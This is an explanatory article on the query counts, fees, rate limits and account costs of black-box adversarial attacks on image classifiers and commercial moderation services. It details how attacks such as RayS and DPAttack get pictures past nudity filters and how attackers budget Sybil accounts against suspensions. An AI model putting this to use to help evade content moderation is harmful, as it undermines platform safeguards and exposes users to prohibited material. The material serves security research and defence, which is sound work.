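# The cost of query budgets in black-box attacks on machine-learning services

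## What is a query budget, and what does an attacker pay for?

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker can send the model inputs and see its answers but cannot see its parameters, the numbers set during training. A query is one input and the answer to it. Queries are the attacker's main way of learning about the model, so researchers usually rate these attacks by the number of queries they need. Published figures range from a few hundred to several million. Some services charge for each query. Others are free but limit how much a user can send in a day and close the accounts of people who submit forbidden material. The query budget is the largest number of queries an attacker can make given these fees and restrictions.

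*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) considers a social network that runs every uploaded picture through a nudity classifier. An attacker wants to change a rejected picture so slightly that people still see the same picture but the classifier accepts it. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. An attacker who had the classifier's parameters could compute how to change each pixel to lower the "nudity" score fastest, and would never need to upload a failed attempt. Without the parameters, the attacker learns from each upload only whether that picture is accepted or rejected.

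Each answer from the filter gives the attacker at most one bit of information, but the answers add up. Suppose the attacker blends the original picture, which the filter rejects, with a harmless one that it accepts. By halving the interval between the two with each upload, the attacker can find where the answer changes to within a thousandth of the distance in about ten queries. The picture at that point still looks like a blend, so the attacker has to find another direction in which the boundary between accepted and rejected pictures is closer to the original. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers that could change. The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, searches by random walk. It starts from an accepted picture, tries small random steps along the boundary and towards the original, and keeps those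 that the model still accepts. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, it needs over 100,000 queries to produce reliably small changes, a number that later attacks cut by one to three orders of magnitude.

### What the attacker sees, and what counts as success

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts black-box attacks by the model outputs they use. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores. Decision-based attacks use only the final label, which is all that the picture filter returns. Many commercial services return scores for only a few of the most likely labels.

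Scores help because they change before the label does, so the attacker can see that a step was useful. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked one classifier, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, under three kinds of feedback in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

| What each answer contains | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
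| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 200. Part of that gap comes from the algorithms of 2018, not from the feedback itself. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and built an improved attack for the middle row, but an existing attack that used only labels still mostly outperformed it. Less feedback makes the problem harder, but the best-known attack for the harder problem can still outperform attacks that use more feedback.

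These attacks were targeted, meaning that each had to produce one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. If a filter has only two possible answers, only one of them is wrong, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

Success also depends on the perturbation size, which is how much the attacker may change the input. Researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 8/255, which Debenedetti and colleagues use on ImageNet, means that no value moves by more than 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their l2 benchmark is a distance of 10 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, that is between 6 and 7 steps per value. An attack that may make larger changes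 generally needs fewer queries, so query counts are comparable only at the same norm and the same size.

Real attackers may not care about either norm. In a study described by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, which doesn't require an optimisation algorithm or the thousands of queries it would use.

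### Count, budget and cap

The query count is the number of queries an attack uses before it succeeds or stops. It depends on the attack, the model and the input. The query budget depends on the attacker's money and time, rate limits (caps on how many queries an account may make in a given period) and the chance of detection. In experiments, researchers also cap the number of queries for each input and record a failure if the attack hasn't succeeded by then.

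Much of the literature calls this cap the "query budget". *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines it as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack has failed. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues compared 47 papers on model extraction, the use of a model's answers to build a copy of it. They found that researchers use "query budget" and "number of queries" interchangeably, although the budget is an upper limit that the researchers chose themselves and the attack may have needed far fewer queries.

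The difference matters once queries cost money. Ilyas and colleagues capped their score-based attack at a million queries and said this was not meant as a real-world limit. They also reported that Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, after the first 2,500. If their target had the same pricing, an attacker with ten dollars to spend on one picture could make about 6,700 queries. The median attack needs 11,550, so an attack with a published success rate of 99.2% would work less than half the time on this budget.

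Some caps are meant to reflect an attacker's situation. Debenedetti and colleagues stopped each attack at 1,000 rejected queries per picture because they thought larger numbers were probably not viable against a system with any monitoring. That limit is a judgement about platforms, but it is more informative than a round cap of one million queries.

### The attacker's bill

*Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) already treated each query as carrying either a cost or a risk of detection. Debenedetti and colleagues later wrote the cost as a sum with two prices, a small one for every query and a much larger one for queries that the filter rejects. A fuller account also needs the work done beforehand, the accounts and the time:

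total cost = fixed preparation + (queries × fee) + (flagged queries × penalty) + (accounts × price per account) + (time × value of time)

- Fixed preparation is whatever the attacker spends regardless of how many queries follow: collecting data, writing and testing code, perhaps training a surrogate model, which is a model the attacker holds locally as a stand-in for the target. In a transfer attack, where the attacker prepares the adversarial example on the surrogate and only then sends it to the target, this is nearly the whole bill. The drawback is a lower success rate.
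- The fee is the price the service charges for one query.
- A flagged query is one that the target model classifies as forbidden content, whatever the content really is. A photograph of a puppy that the filter mistakes for nudity is a flagged query, while a successful adversarial example is not. The penalty is the average loss that one flag brings.
- Accounts are those the attacker has to obtain, including replacements for suspended ones. Several accounts that look independent but belong to one party are Sybil accounts.
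- Time runs from the first query to the last, and its value includes the computer that runs the attack. Slow answers and rate limits both lengthen it.

The query budget is the largest number of queries for which this total stays within the money and days the attacker has.

The penalty for flagged queries may itself consist of lost accounts, which an estimate can then count twice. In a test on a commercial nudity detector, Debenedetti and colleagues needed 79 flagged queries to get a picture through. They then considered a platform with rules like Meta's, where seven violations bring a one-day block on posting, and assumed a new account after every seven flags, for a total of 12 accounts. An estimate can include either the full price of 12 accounts or a seventh of an account's price for each of the 79 flags, but including both roughly doubles the cost. The simplest rule is to count lost accounts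 under accounts and include in the penalty only a flag's other effects, such as a delay or a blocked internet address.

Accepted queries can use up accounts too. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers an attack designed to avoid flags, which makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, assuming ten violations per account. The accepted queries would use up about 400, because X allows 2,400 posts a day and the example assumes the attacker switches to a new account each time they reach that limit. The paper's point is that accepted queries can use up more accounts in total than flagged ones if there are enough of them, even though each uses less of an account.

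Adding the two figures would overcount the accounts needed, since one account can take ten flags as well as a day's worth of accepted posts. The attacker could also manage with fewer than 400 accounts. The ten that the flags use up anyway could submit the million posts in about six weeks, if nobody at the platform reacted to the volume. The rate limit sets the number of account-days, and the attacker can choose to use more accounts or take more days.

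### Which costs dominate where

At a paid prediction API, an interface through which customers send inputs to a model and pay per answer, the fee usually matters most, followed by time if the service is slow or limits the rate of queries. Flags hardly matter. The nudity detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested charges the same for every query, as one would expect, since its customers routinely send it nudity. At Clarifai's old price, ignoring the free allowance, the median attacks in the table above would cost about $28, $119 and $6,480 per picture. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the few earlier tests of decision-based attacks on commercial systems used three to five pictures because of the expense.

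An attacker querying a moderation filter inside a platform, by contrast, pays no fee because uploading is free. The attacker instead incurs flags, uses up accounts and spends time waiting. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that one account can make at least a thousand to ten thousand times as many accepted queries as flagged ones. They call this an educated guess, since platforms publish little about their filters. They also speculate, by analogy with Facebook, that X suspends an account after five to ten violations.

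Which of two attacks is better can therefore depend on the setting. In the test on the commercial detector, an ordinary attack called RayS used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A variant designed to avoid flags used 311, of which 79 were flagged. RayS costs 28% less for an attacker who pays by the query, but on a platform that tolerates seven flags per account, it needs 25 accounts while the variant needs 12.

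Outsiders can barely query some filters. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise attack research for assuming unrestricted access, and discuss a published attack on a hospital system that detects improper access to patient records. A nurse or doctor who wanted to probe that detector would first have to request access to it, which is itself an anomaly, and then send it many spurious queries. Here the query budget may be close to zero however much the attacker can afford to spend, and a transfer attack may be the only option.

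The remaining setting is a model on a device that the attacker owns. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the model's parameters but still returns its answers. Nobody charges a fee or closes an account, and the attacker can query as often as they like. The attacker still has to prepare the attack, which includes buying the device, and wait for the queries to run. At an assumed ten answers per second, even the 2.7 million queries of the label-only attack would take a little over three days. Some devices may restrict queries, however. Debenedetti and colleagues count a phone's authentication mechanism among the systems that may log queries and throttle or disable access, so rejected attempts can again limit the attacker, even though no platform is involved.

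## How many queries does an attack need, and why has the number fallen?

In 2018, the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues used a median of 2.7 million queries per picture. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a median of 39 queries for DPAttack, another label-only attack. The older attack was targeted and DPAttack was not, but query counts have also fallen substantially for attacks on the same task.

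### Estimating a gradient from scores

To change a classifier's answer efficiently, an attacker needs the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value. A score-based attacker can estimate each entry with two queries, one with that value raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly, then divide the difference between the scores by the distance between the two inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so estimating the whole gradient takes 301,056 queries. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so an attack that estimates it again at each of ten steps would use about three million queries.

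Attackers can succeed with far fewer queries because they don't need an accurate gradient. The attack changes each value only a little, and the label flips once enough of the changes push the same way. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks succeeded on more than 70% of pictures after finding the right sign (up or down) for only the 20–30% of values with the steepest slopes.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method behind Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack, changes all 150,528 values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, which contains one random number for each value, and queries the picture twice: once moved a small distance η along u and once moved the same distance the other way. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, write the estimate from q such directions as follows,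 where x is the picture and S is the score that the attacker wants to raise:

gradient estimate = (1/q) × sum over all u of [S(x + ηu) − S(x − ηu)] / (2η) × u

The estimate weights each direction by how much it raises the score, with a negative weight if it lowers the score, so the average points roughly towards higher scores. This takes 2q queries, regardless of the size of the picture.

An estimate of the gradient from 50 random directions among 150,528 dimensions is very rough. The cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On average, a query along a random direction gives the attacker no more information than a query on a randomly chosen pixel value. The attacker saves queries by acting on the rough estimate, taking a step after 100 queries instead of the 301,056 needed to estimate the gradient one value at a time.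 Each step can change every pixel, and the attacker can stop as soon as the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues report a median of 11,550 queries for a whole attack, less than 4% of the number needed for a single value-by-value estimate.

Later score-based methods use even fewer queries per estimate. ZOsignSGD compares the image shifted in each random direction with the same unshifted image, so q directions take q + 1 queries instead of 2q. Bandits carries its estimate over from one step to the next and corrects it with two queries at a time.

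### Fewer dimensions and random search

The accuracy of a random-direction estimate depends on the number of directions relative to the number of dimensions, so an attacker can also save queries by searching a smaller space. Neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes, so an attack can change a block of them together. Cutting the dimensions from 150,528 to 11,000 improves the estimate about as much as testing 14 times as many directions, if the smaller space still contains good directions.

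Chen and colleagues search the internal representation of a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. This representation describes a picture with fewer numbers than the pixels do, and most changes to those numbers still give a natural-looking picture. With up to 720 queries per picture, their attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. But they set no limit on how far the final pixel values could move, so their query count isn't comparable with those for attacks that must stay within a norm bound.

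Random search doesn't use a gradient. Square Attack picks a random square in the picture, shifts each colour channel inside it up or down by the full permitted amount, and keeps the change if the score improves. Each attempt takes one query. This works much better than changing random pixels because image classifiers are sensitive to square patches of colour. The attacker also uses no queries on small steps, since every change is as large as allowed. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), Square Attack usually needs a few dozen queries.

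### Searching with labels only

A decision-based attacker has no score to follow, so the answers are informative only near the boundary where the label changes. Debenedetti and colleagues break existing attacks down into two operations. A check uses one query to find whether a given point lies beyond the boundary. A distance measurement finds how far away the boundary is in a given direction, usually by binary search, which takes about ten queries.

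The Boundary Attack is a random walk that only checks whether the result of each step is still adversarial. It makes little use of what failed steps reveal about the shape of the boundary. OPT, which came soon after, tries to estimate that shape. It measures the distance to the boundary in the current direction and in many slightly different ones, then uses the differences in distance to estimate which change of direction would bring the boundary closer. With 200 random directions, one such estimate takes about 2,000 queries.

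Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump replace most of these measurements with checks. Suppose the attacker knows the boundary is at distance r in the current direction. They tilt the direction slightly and query the point at the same distance r. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and if not, it is farther away. The attacker learns only the sign of the change in distance, but needs one query instead of ten.

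The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive the average squared cosine between a sign-only estimate and the true gradient. For q random directions at right angles to each other in d dimensions, it is

(1/d) × [(2/π)(q − 1) + 1]

With exact slopes, the squared cosine would be q/d. For 200 directions, using only the signs gives about 64% of that value with a tenth of the queries.

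In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues ran these attacks, all untargeted, on the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each count is the median number of queries an attack needed to shrink an image's perturbation to the stated size.

| Perturbation size | Attack | Median total queries | Share spent on distance measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 distance of 10 | OPT | 9,731 | 98% |
| l2 distance of 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 0% |
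| l2 distance of 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 23% |
| l2 distance of 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 7% |
| l-infinity distance of 8/255 | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 8% |
| l-infinity distance of 8/255 | RayS | 328 | 64% |

OPT needed more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack, the random walk it was meant to improve on, because it used nearly all of them for binary searches. Sign-OPT estimates the same gradient from signs and needed less than a third as many queries as OPT. The Boundary Attack's median of 4,555 queries is far below the 100,000 or more it needs to find small perturbations reliably, because an l2 distance of 10 is a fairly loose requirement and the median doesn't show how many queries the harder half of the pictures need.

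RayS needs few queries because it searches a much simpler set of directions. Under an l-infinity limit, changing every pixel value by the full allowance counts as no larger a change than changing one value by that amount, so RayS considers only directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all values moving up, then reverses the sign for large blocks of values, then for blocks half that size, and so on. After each reversal, it uses one query to check whether the boundary is closer in the new direction, and measures the new distance only if it is. HopSkipJump took about 11 times as many queries to reach the same l-infinity distance.

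RayS's figure of 328 queries can't be compared with the l2 figures, because changing every value in a picture by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 12.2, which would fail the l2 test. RayS also gets stuck at very small perturbations because it never accepts a step that makes its result temporarily worse. Debenedetti and colleagues found that HopSkipJump overtakes RayS given enough queries.

Researchers have since improved both approaches. ADBA, a successor to RayS, queries two candidate directions at the current distance and, if only one changes the label, takes that one without measuring anything. If both do, it shortens the distance only as far as needed to determine which is better. ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to the gradient-based attacks. It tracks the direction in which the search has been moving and estimates the next gradient slightly ahead of the current position.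 Each estimate is as rough as before, but the search needs fewer of them.

### A surrogate as a guide

An attacker can use a surrogate model to choose a direction before querying the target. Computing the surrogate's gradient requires no queries to the target, and different classifiers trained for the same task often share some weaknesses. PARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, tests surrogate gradients on the target along with other directions. It weights each direction according to the target's answers, so a misleading surrogate wastes some queries but doesn't ruin the attack.

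Even a poor surrogate can save many queries. If the cosine between its gradient and the target's is only 0.1, the squared cosine is 0.01, compared with an average of 1/150,528 for a random direction. One measurement along the surrogate's gradient would then be as useful as about 1,500 along random directions.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks. Score-based attacks that used a surrogate model needed the fewest queries and also smaller perturbations. The saving in queries depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. Liu and colleagues point out that it shrinks considerably when the surrogate is a convolutional network, which processes an image through small neighbourhoods, and the target is a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image directly. Using a surrogate also replaces some of the querying with preparation.

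### What raises the count

Targeted attacks need more queries mainly because it is harder to find a starting point for them. A large enough change in nearly any direction will produce some wrong label, but very few directions lead to one particular label out of a thousand. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this on ImageNet. They took directions pointing from one picture towards another, kept only the signs, and checked whether the chosen target label appeared anywhere along the resulting direction. It did in 0.5% of cases when the second picture came from an unrelated class, and in 10% when it came from the target class.

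GuidedRay therefore starts from a picture of the target class, crops, rotates and recolours it to make many variants, and tests the direction towards each with a single query. Once a direction works, the attack continues as RayS does. With an l-infinity limit of 0.2, or 51/255, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet pictures within 5,000 queries. RayS, which doesn't use an example of the target class, succeeded on none. The successful GuidedRay attacks used a median of 644.5 queries, but fewer than half of all its attacks succeeded, so the median over all pictures would be above 5,000. With 30 example pictures instead of one, the success rate rose to 77.4%.

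Attacks also usually need more queries when the service returns only labels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger, and *Random Logit Scaling* contrasts their dozens of queries with the thousands that decision-based attacks require. The second comparison is out of date for untargeted attacks on an ordinary classifier under an l-infinity limit, where the label-only DPAttack also needs only dozens. It still holds in other settings. For example, Chen and colleagues' score-based attack did better than a label-only version of HopSkipJump that was given ten times as many queries, when both searched a diffusion model's representation.

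Developers can make a classifier more robust by including adversarial examples in its training data. Yuan and colleagues tested GuidedRay on two ResNet-50 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using a perturbation limit of 0.03 and a cap of 5,000 queries for both. It succeeded on 81.0% of pictures with the ordinary classifier and 5.7% with the robustly trained one. More queries would probably close only part of this gap, because some pictures may have no adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

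A smaller permitted perturbation has a similar effect, because fewer directions reach the boundary within the limit. Liu and colleagues tested ADBA on Tencent's image-labelling service and found that it succeeded on 56% of pictures with an l-infinity limit of 0.1 and on 33% with a limit of 0.05.

Real services also make small perturbations harder to find because they accept only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. The smallest possible change to a pixel is therefore 1/255, while laboratory attacks often rely on much finer steps. With a limit of 8/255, a RayS direction has only eight possible distances within the limit, and the attack can't detect an improvement smaller than one step. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is why the commercial nudity detector was so much harder to fool than their other targets. The 225 queries RayS needed there were for a median perturbation of 32/255,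 four times the size in the ResNet-50 comparison.

The number of queries also depends on the picture and the type of model. Zheng and colleagues found that pictures far from the decision boundary take more queries with every query-based attack, and that newer architectures such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resist attacks better than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Much of the literature, including the comparison above, uses ResNet-50, so those query counts are probably on the low side for current systems.

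### The best counts of 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues tested RayS, ADBA and DPAttack against a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures. All three attacks were untargeted and used only the labels the model returned, and all three succeeded on every picture within 5,000 queries.

| Attack | Success within 100 queries | Success within 1,000 queries | Median queries (cap of 5,000) | Mean queries (cap of 5,000) |
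|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 263 | 522 |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 102 | 249 |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 39 | 180 |

The l-infinity limit was 0.05 (12.75/255), roughly 60% looser than the 8/255 in the 2023 comparison. DPAttack's mean is more than four times its median because a minority of difficult pictures still takes hundreds or thousands of queries. An attacker who has one particular picture to get through can't count on needing only 39 queries.

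DPAttack's main improvement is its starting direction. RayS and ADBA begin by moving every pixel value the same way. DPAttack analyses how quickly brightness and colour vary across the picture and generates a pattern of changes with a similar mix of coarse and fine detail. Classifiers tend to be sensitive to this kind of pattern, and computing it takes no queries. In a typical picture, the boundary is 0.069 away in DPAttack's starting direction and 0.533 away in RayS's. The limit is 0.05, so DPAttack starts its search close to success. A version with the pattern size that had worked best in the tests succeeded on 37% of pictures within ten queries. A real attacker wouldn't know that size in advance, and the version in the table uses about 15 queries per picture to find a suitable one.

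The search that follows also needs fewer queries, because DPAttack groups neighbouring values that its starting pattern moves in the same direction and treats each group as one unit. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search, depending on the pattern size, instead of 150,528 separate values.

Liu and colleagues also attacked image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. With the same limit of 0.05, DPAttack needed a median of 21 to 23 queries and succeeded on 75% to 100% of pictures, depending on the service. ADBA needed a median of 25 to 61 queries and succeeded on 33% to 83%. These counts are much lower than RayS's 225 on the nudity detector, even though the permitted change was smaller. The difference in task is probably part of the reason. A general labelling service chooses among many similar labels, and any change in the top one counted as a success, whereas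 a nudity filter has to make a much larger mistake for an attack to succeed.

In its developers' tests, GuidedRay had higher success rates than five other targeted label-only attacks at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries. It needed 641 queries per picture to reach a 20% success rate on ImageNet, while the best of the others needed 1,557. Targeted attacks on a thousand-class model thus still need at least ten times as many queries as untargeted ones, even with a much looser perturbation limit.

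Comparisons between new attacks and old ones can mislead, because the results depend on how researchers set up the older attack. In tests by Liu and colleagues, HopSkipJump succeeded on 21% of pictures within 5,000 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues used the same dataset and model architecture, and HopSkipJump succeeded on half of their pictures within 3,591 queries, even with a stricter limit on how much it could change each picture. The improvement from RayS to DPAttack is more trustworthy, since RayS's median of 263 queries is close to what one would expect from its earlier median of 328 under a tighter limit.

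### Are the gains slowing?

On an ordinary classifier, the percentage reduction in queries from one attack to the next has held steady, though the absolute savings are now small compared with the tens of thousands of queries saved by early improvements. ADBA reduced RayS's median by 61%, saving 161 queries, and DPAttack reduced ADBA's by 62%, saving 63.

Six years of work have made easy attacks much faster but have only slightly raised success rates against robustly trained models. Within 1,000 queries on a robust ImageNet classifier, RayS (2020) succeeded on 44.5% of images, ADBA on 45.0%, and the two versions of DPAttack on 48.5% and 50.5%. On a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, RayS succeeded on 20.5% and the best attack on 22.5%.

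The shape of the gradient is part of what limits the search. RayS and its successors save queries by changing blocks of values together, which works only if the values in a block should move the same way. If they should move in opposite directions, their effects cancel out and the attacker sees no improvement. Liu and colleagues found that among the 2% of values with the steepest slopes, which matter most to the attack, the sign of the slope changes at nearly every value in convolutional networks and about every two values in transformers. An attack that repeatedly halves its blocks needs 16 or 17 levels to isolate one such value.

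In an untargeted label-only attack, each answer is a yes or a no, so 39 answers can distinguish at most 2^39 possibilities, or about 550 billion. Raising or lowering each value in a picture with 150,528 values gives 2^150,528 possible patterns. The answers can therefore determine only a tiny part of the final pattern, and the rest has to come from the starting direction and the way the attack groups pixels. Further reductions in the number of queries will probably come from better guesses before the first query, based on the picture's statistics or a surrogate model.

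## What do a service's prices and rate limits make an attack cost?

DPAttack needs a median of 39 queries, which would cost an attacker about six cents at Google's list price. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack needs 2.7 million, which would cost about $4,050 at the same price and take at least 25 hours at Google's published rate limit. These estimates are for an attacker who is an ordinary paying customer of the service.

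### List prices and free allowances

Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) charge for image recognition by the picture. The customer sends a picture and gets back labels for what it shows, or a judgement on whether it contains nudity, violence or similar material. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* list prices in dollars, while Microsoft's *Azure AI Services* lists them in yuan for its cloud in China. The price per picture falls after a certain monthly volume.

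| Service | Free pictures per month | Starting price per 1,000 | Price per 1,000 at higher volumes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, labels | 1,000 | $1.50 | $1.00 above 5 million | September 2025 |
| Google Cloud Vision, explicit content | 1,000 | $1.50, or free with labels | $0.60 above 5 million | September 2025 |
| Amazon Rekognition, labels or moderation | 1,000 for the first 12 months | $1.00 | $0.80 above 1 million, $0.60 above 5 million, $0.25 above 35 million | July 2026 |
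| Microsoft Azure in China, labels or adult content | – | ¥6.36 | ¥5.09 above 1 million, ¥4.13 above 10 million | April 2025 |

At about seven yuan to the dollar, the Chinese price is roughly 90 cents. Elsewhere, Microsoft's prices vary with the customer's agreement, the currency and the date of purchase. Microsoft's separate service for harmful material, Azure AI Content Safety, included 5,000 free pictures a month in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the company throttles free users who reach their limit and bills paying customers for each picture they submit.

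These prices have changed little in the past seven years. Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand was relatively high. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) used a price of $1.50, and attack research in 2023 quoted $1 to $1.50. Amazon announced a reduction of "up to 38%" in November 2021, but only large customers benefited. The first million pictures a month cost $1.00 per thousand before the cut (AWS, *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%*, 2021) and still do. The price for the largest volumes has dropped from 40 cents to 25. Amazon's free allowance has shrunk from 5,000 pictures a month to 1,000 for each of its two main groups of functions.

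An attacker who needs a few hundred or a few thousand queries doesn't qualify for a volume discount and pays about the same price per query as in 2019. If attacks on these services have become cheaper since then, that is because they require fewer queries.

### Rate limits

Google Cloud (August 2026) allows 1,800 requests per minute for each project, the unit in which a customer groups their applications. A request can contain up to 16 pictures, but Google also limits labelling to 1,800 pictures per minute, so bundling pictures doesn't speed up an attack on the labelling model. Google publishes no such picture limit for explicit-content detection, so a customer could in theory submit 28,800 pictures per minute to that function.

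Amazon's limits depend on which region receives the queries. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* (2026) lists two sets of defaults for image analysis. One allows 50 queries per second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland and 5 in most other regions, such as London and Tokyo. The other allows 100 and 25. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, an independent list, gives 50 for both labelling and moderation, so the stricter set seems to apply to those two operations. In March 2026, Microsoft allowed 10 transactions per second on the paid plan for Azure Content Moderator, an older service than Content Safety, and 1 on the free plan.

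These limits exist mainly to share out capacity. Google Cloud describes them as a way to ensure fairness and reduce spikes in use, and a request over the limit usually just fails. Customers can also ask for higher limits. According to AWS Fundamentals, 91 of Rekognition's 96 limits are adjustable and Amazon approves most increases within a few hours. Google asks for a justification and reviews each request for a limit above a set maximum, which an attacker may prefer to avoid.

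This table converts query counts into fees and hours for image labels. The fees exclude free allowances, and the hours are for an attacker who constantly sends queries at the maximum permitted rate.

| Queries | Google: fee | Google: hours | Amazon: fee | Amazon: hours at 50 per second | Amazon: hours at 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $0.45 | 0.003 | $0.30 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | $3 | 0.02 | $2 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
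| 10,000 | $15 | 0.09 | $10 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | $150 | 0.93 | $100 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,500 | 9.3 | $1,000 | 5.6 | 56 |

RayS and the l2 version of HopSkipJump fall roughly into the first two rows. OPT and the score-based attack of 2018 take about 10,000 queries, and the original Boundary Attack takes at least 100,000. These costs are for a single picture. They rise if monitoring forces the attacker to send extra queries as camouflage. Copying a model can take many more queries than fooling it once.

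Money limits most attackers on these services more than time does. Querying at the maximum rate costs $162 an hour at Google, $180 in Amazon's fast regions, and $18 in its slow ones. Time would matter more only if the attacker valued an hour of waiting at more than these amounts, and the attacker can do something else while the program runs.

### How long an attack takes

The hours in the table are a minimum, reached only if the attacker always has the next query ready. But many queries depend on earlier answers. In a binary search, for example, the attacker can't choose the second point before learning the result of the first.

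A round is a set of queries that the attacker can prepare without knowing any of the answers in the set. Latency is the time between sending a query and receiving its answer. The elapsed time is at least

the larger of (queries ÷ permitted rate) and (rounds × latency)

Sending queries in parallel shortens an attack only within a round, since the next round can't begin until the current round's answers arrive. If the attacker's own computations are quick and the service answers reliably, the attack's duration is between the larger of the two terms and their sum, so the formula is too low by at most a factor of two.

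The rate limit can slow down an attack such as HopSkipJump. In the comparison by Debenedetti and colleagues, HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries to reach an l-infinity distance of 8/255. About 290 of these were used in binary searches, where the attacker has to send one query at a time. The other 3,300 tested random directions around the current point, and the attacker can send all the tests for one gradient estimate together. Each step includes two binary searches of about ten queries each, so the attack takes about 15 steps and 300 rounds of queries.

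Suppose every answer takes half a second. In an Amazon region that allows five queries per second, HopSkipJump's 3,591 queries take at least 3,591 ÷ 5 = 718 seconds, or about 12 minutes. Without the limit, its 300 rounds would take only 150 seconds, so the attacker spends most of the time waiting because of the rate limit.

RayS, by contrast, is limited by latency. It needed 328 queries for the same task, and nearly all of them have to be sent one at a time, because each change depends on whether the last one helped. The rate limit of five queries per second would allow 328 queries in 66 seconds, but at half a second per round they take 164 seconds, so raising the limit wouldn't make the attack any faster.

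In a region that allows 50 queries per second, latency limits the speed of both attacks, so HopSkipJump takes at least 150 seconds and RayS at least 164. HopSkipJump's additional queries raise only its fee, which is $3.59, compared with 33 cents for RayS.

An attacker can reduce the number of rounds by paying for more queries. An ordinary binary search takes about ten rounds of one query each. If the attacker tests 31 evenly spaced points at once, each round narrows the interval 32-fold, so two rounds achieve the same precision. The search then takes one second instead of five, but uses 62 queries instead of ten. Since RayS uses 64% of its queries for such searches, the change would cut its time from 164 seconds to about 80 and raise the fee from 33 cents to about $1.42. Few attackers would find this worthwhile for a single picture, and a platform that penalises rejected uploads would also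 count many of the extra queries against them.

Latency matters much less to an attacker with many pictures, who can work on the others while waiting for an answer about one. At an average of 328 queries per picture, RayS would take about 46 hours to attack 1,000 pictures one after another, but 1.8 hours if the attacker ran the attacks in parallel at a total of 50 queries per second. The fee is $328 either way.

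### What list prices leave out

New customers may not have to pay. According to Google Cloud's *Vision AI* (2026), they get up to $300 in credits, and AWS has given new customers up to $200 since July 2025. Either sum pays for about 200,000 label queries, enough for every row of the table except the last. The free monthly allowances are worth much less. A Google customer who spread 10,000 queries over ten months would save $13.50 compared with sending them all in one month.

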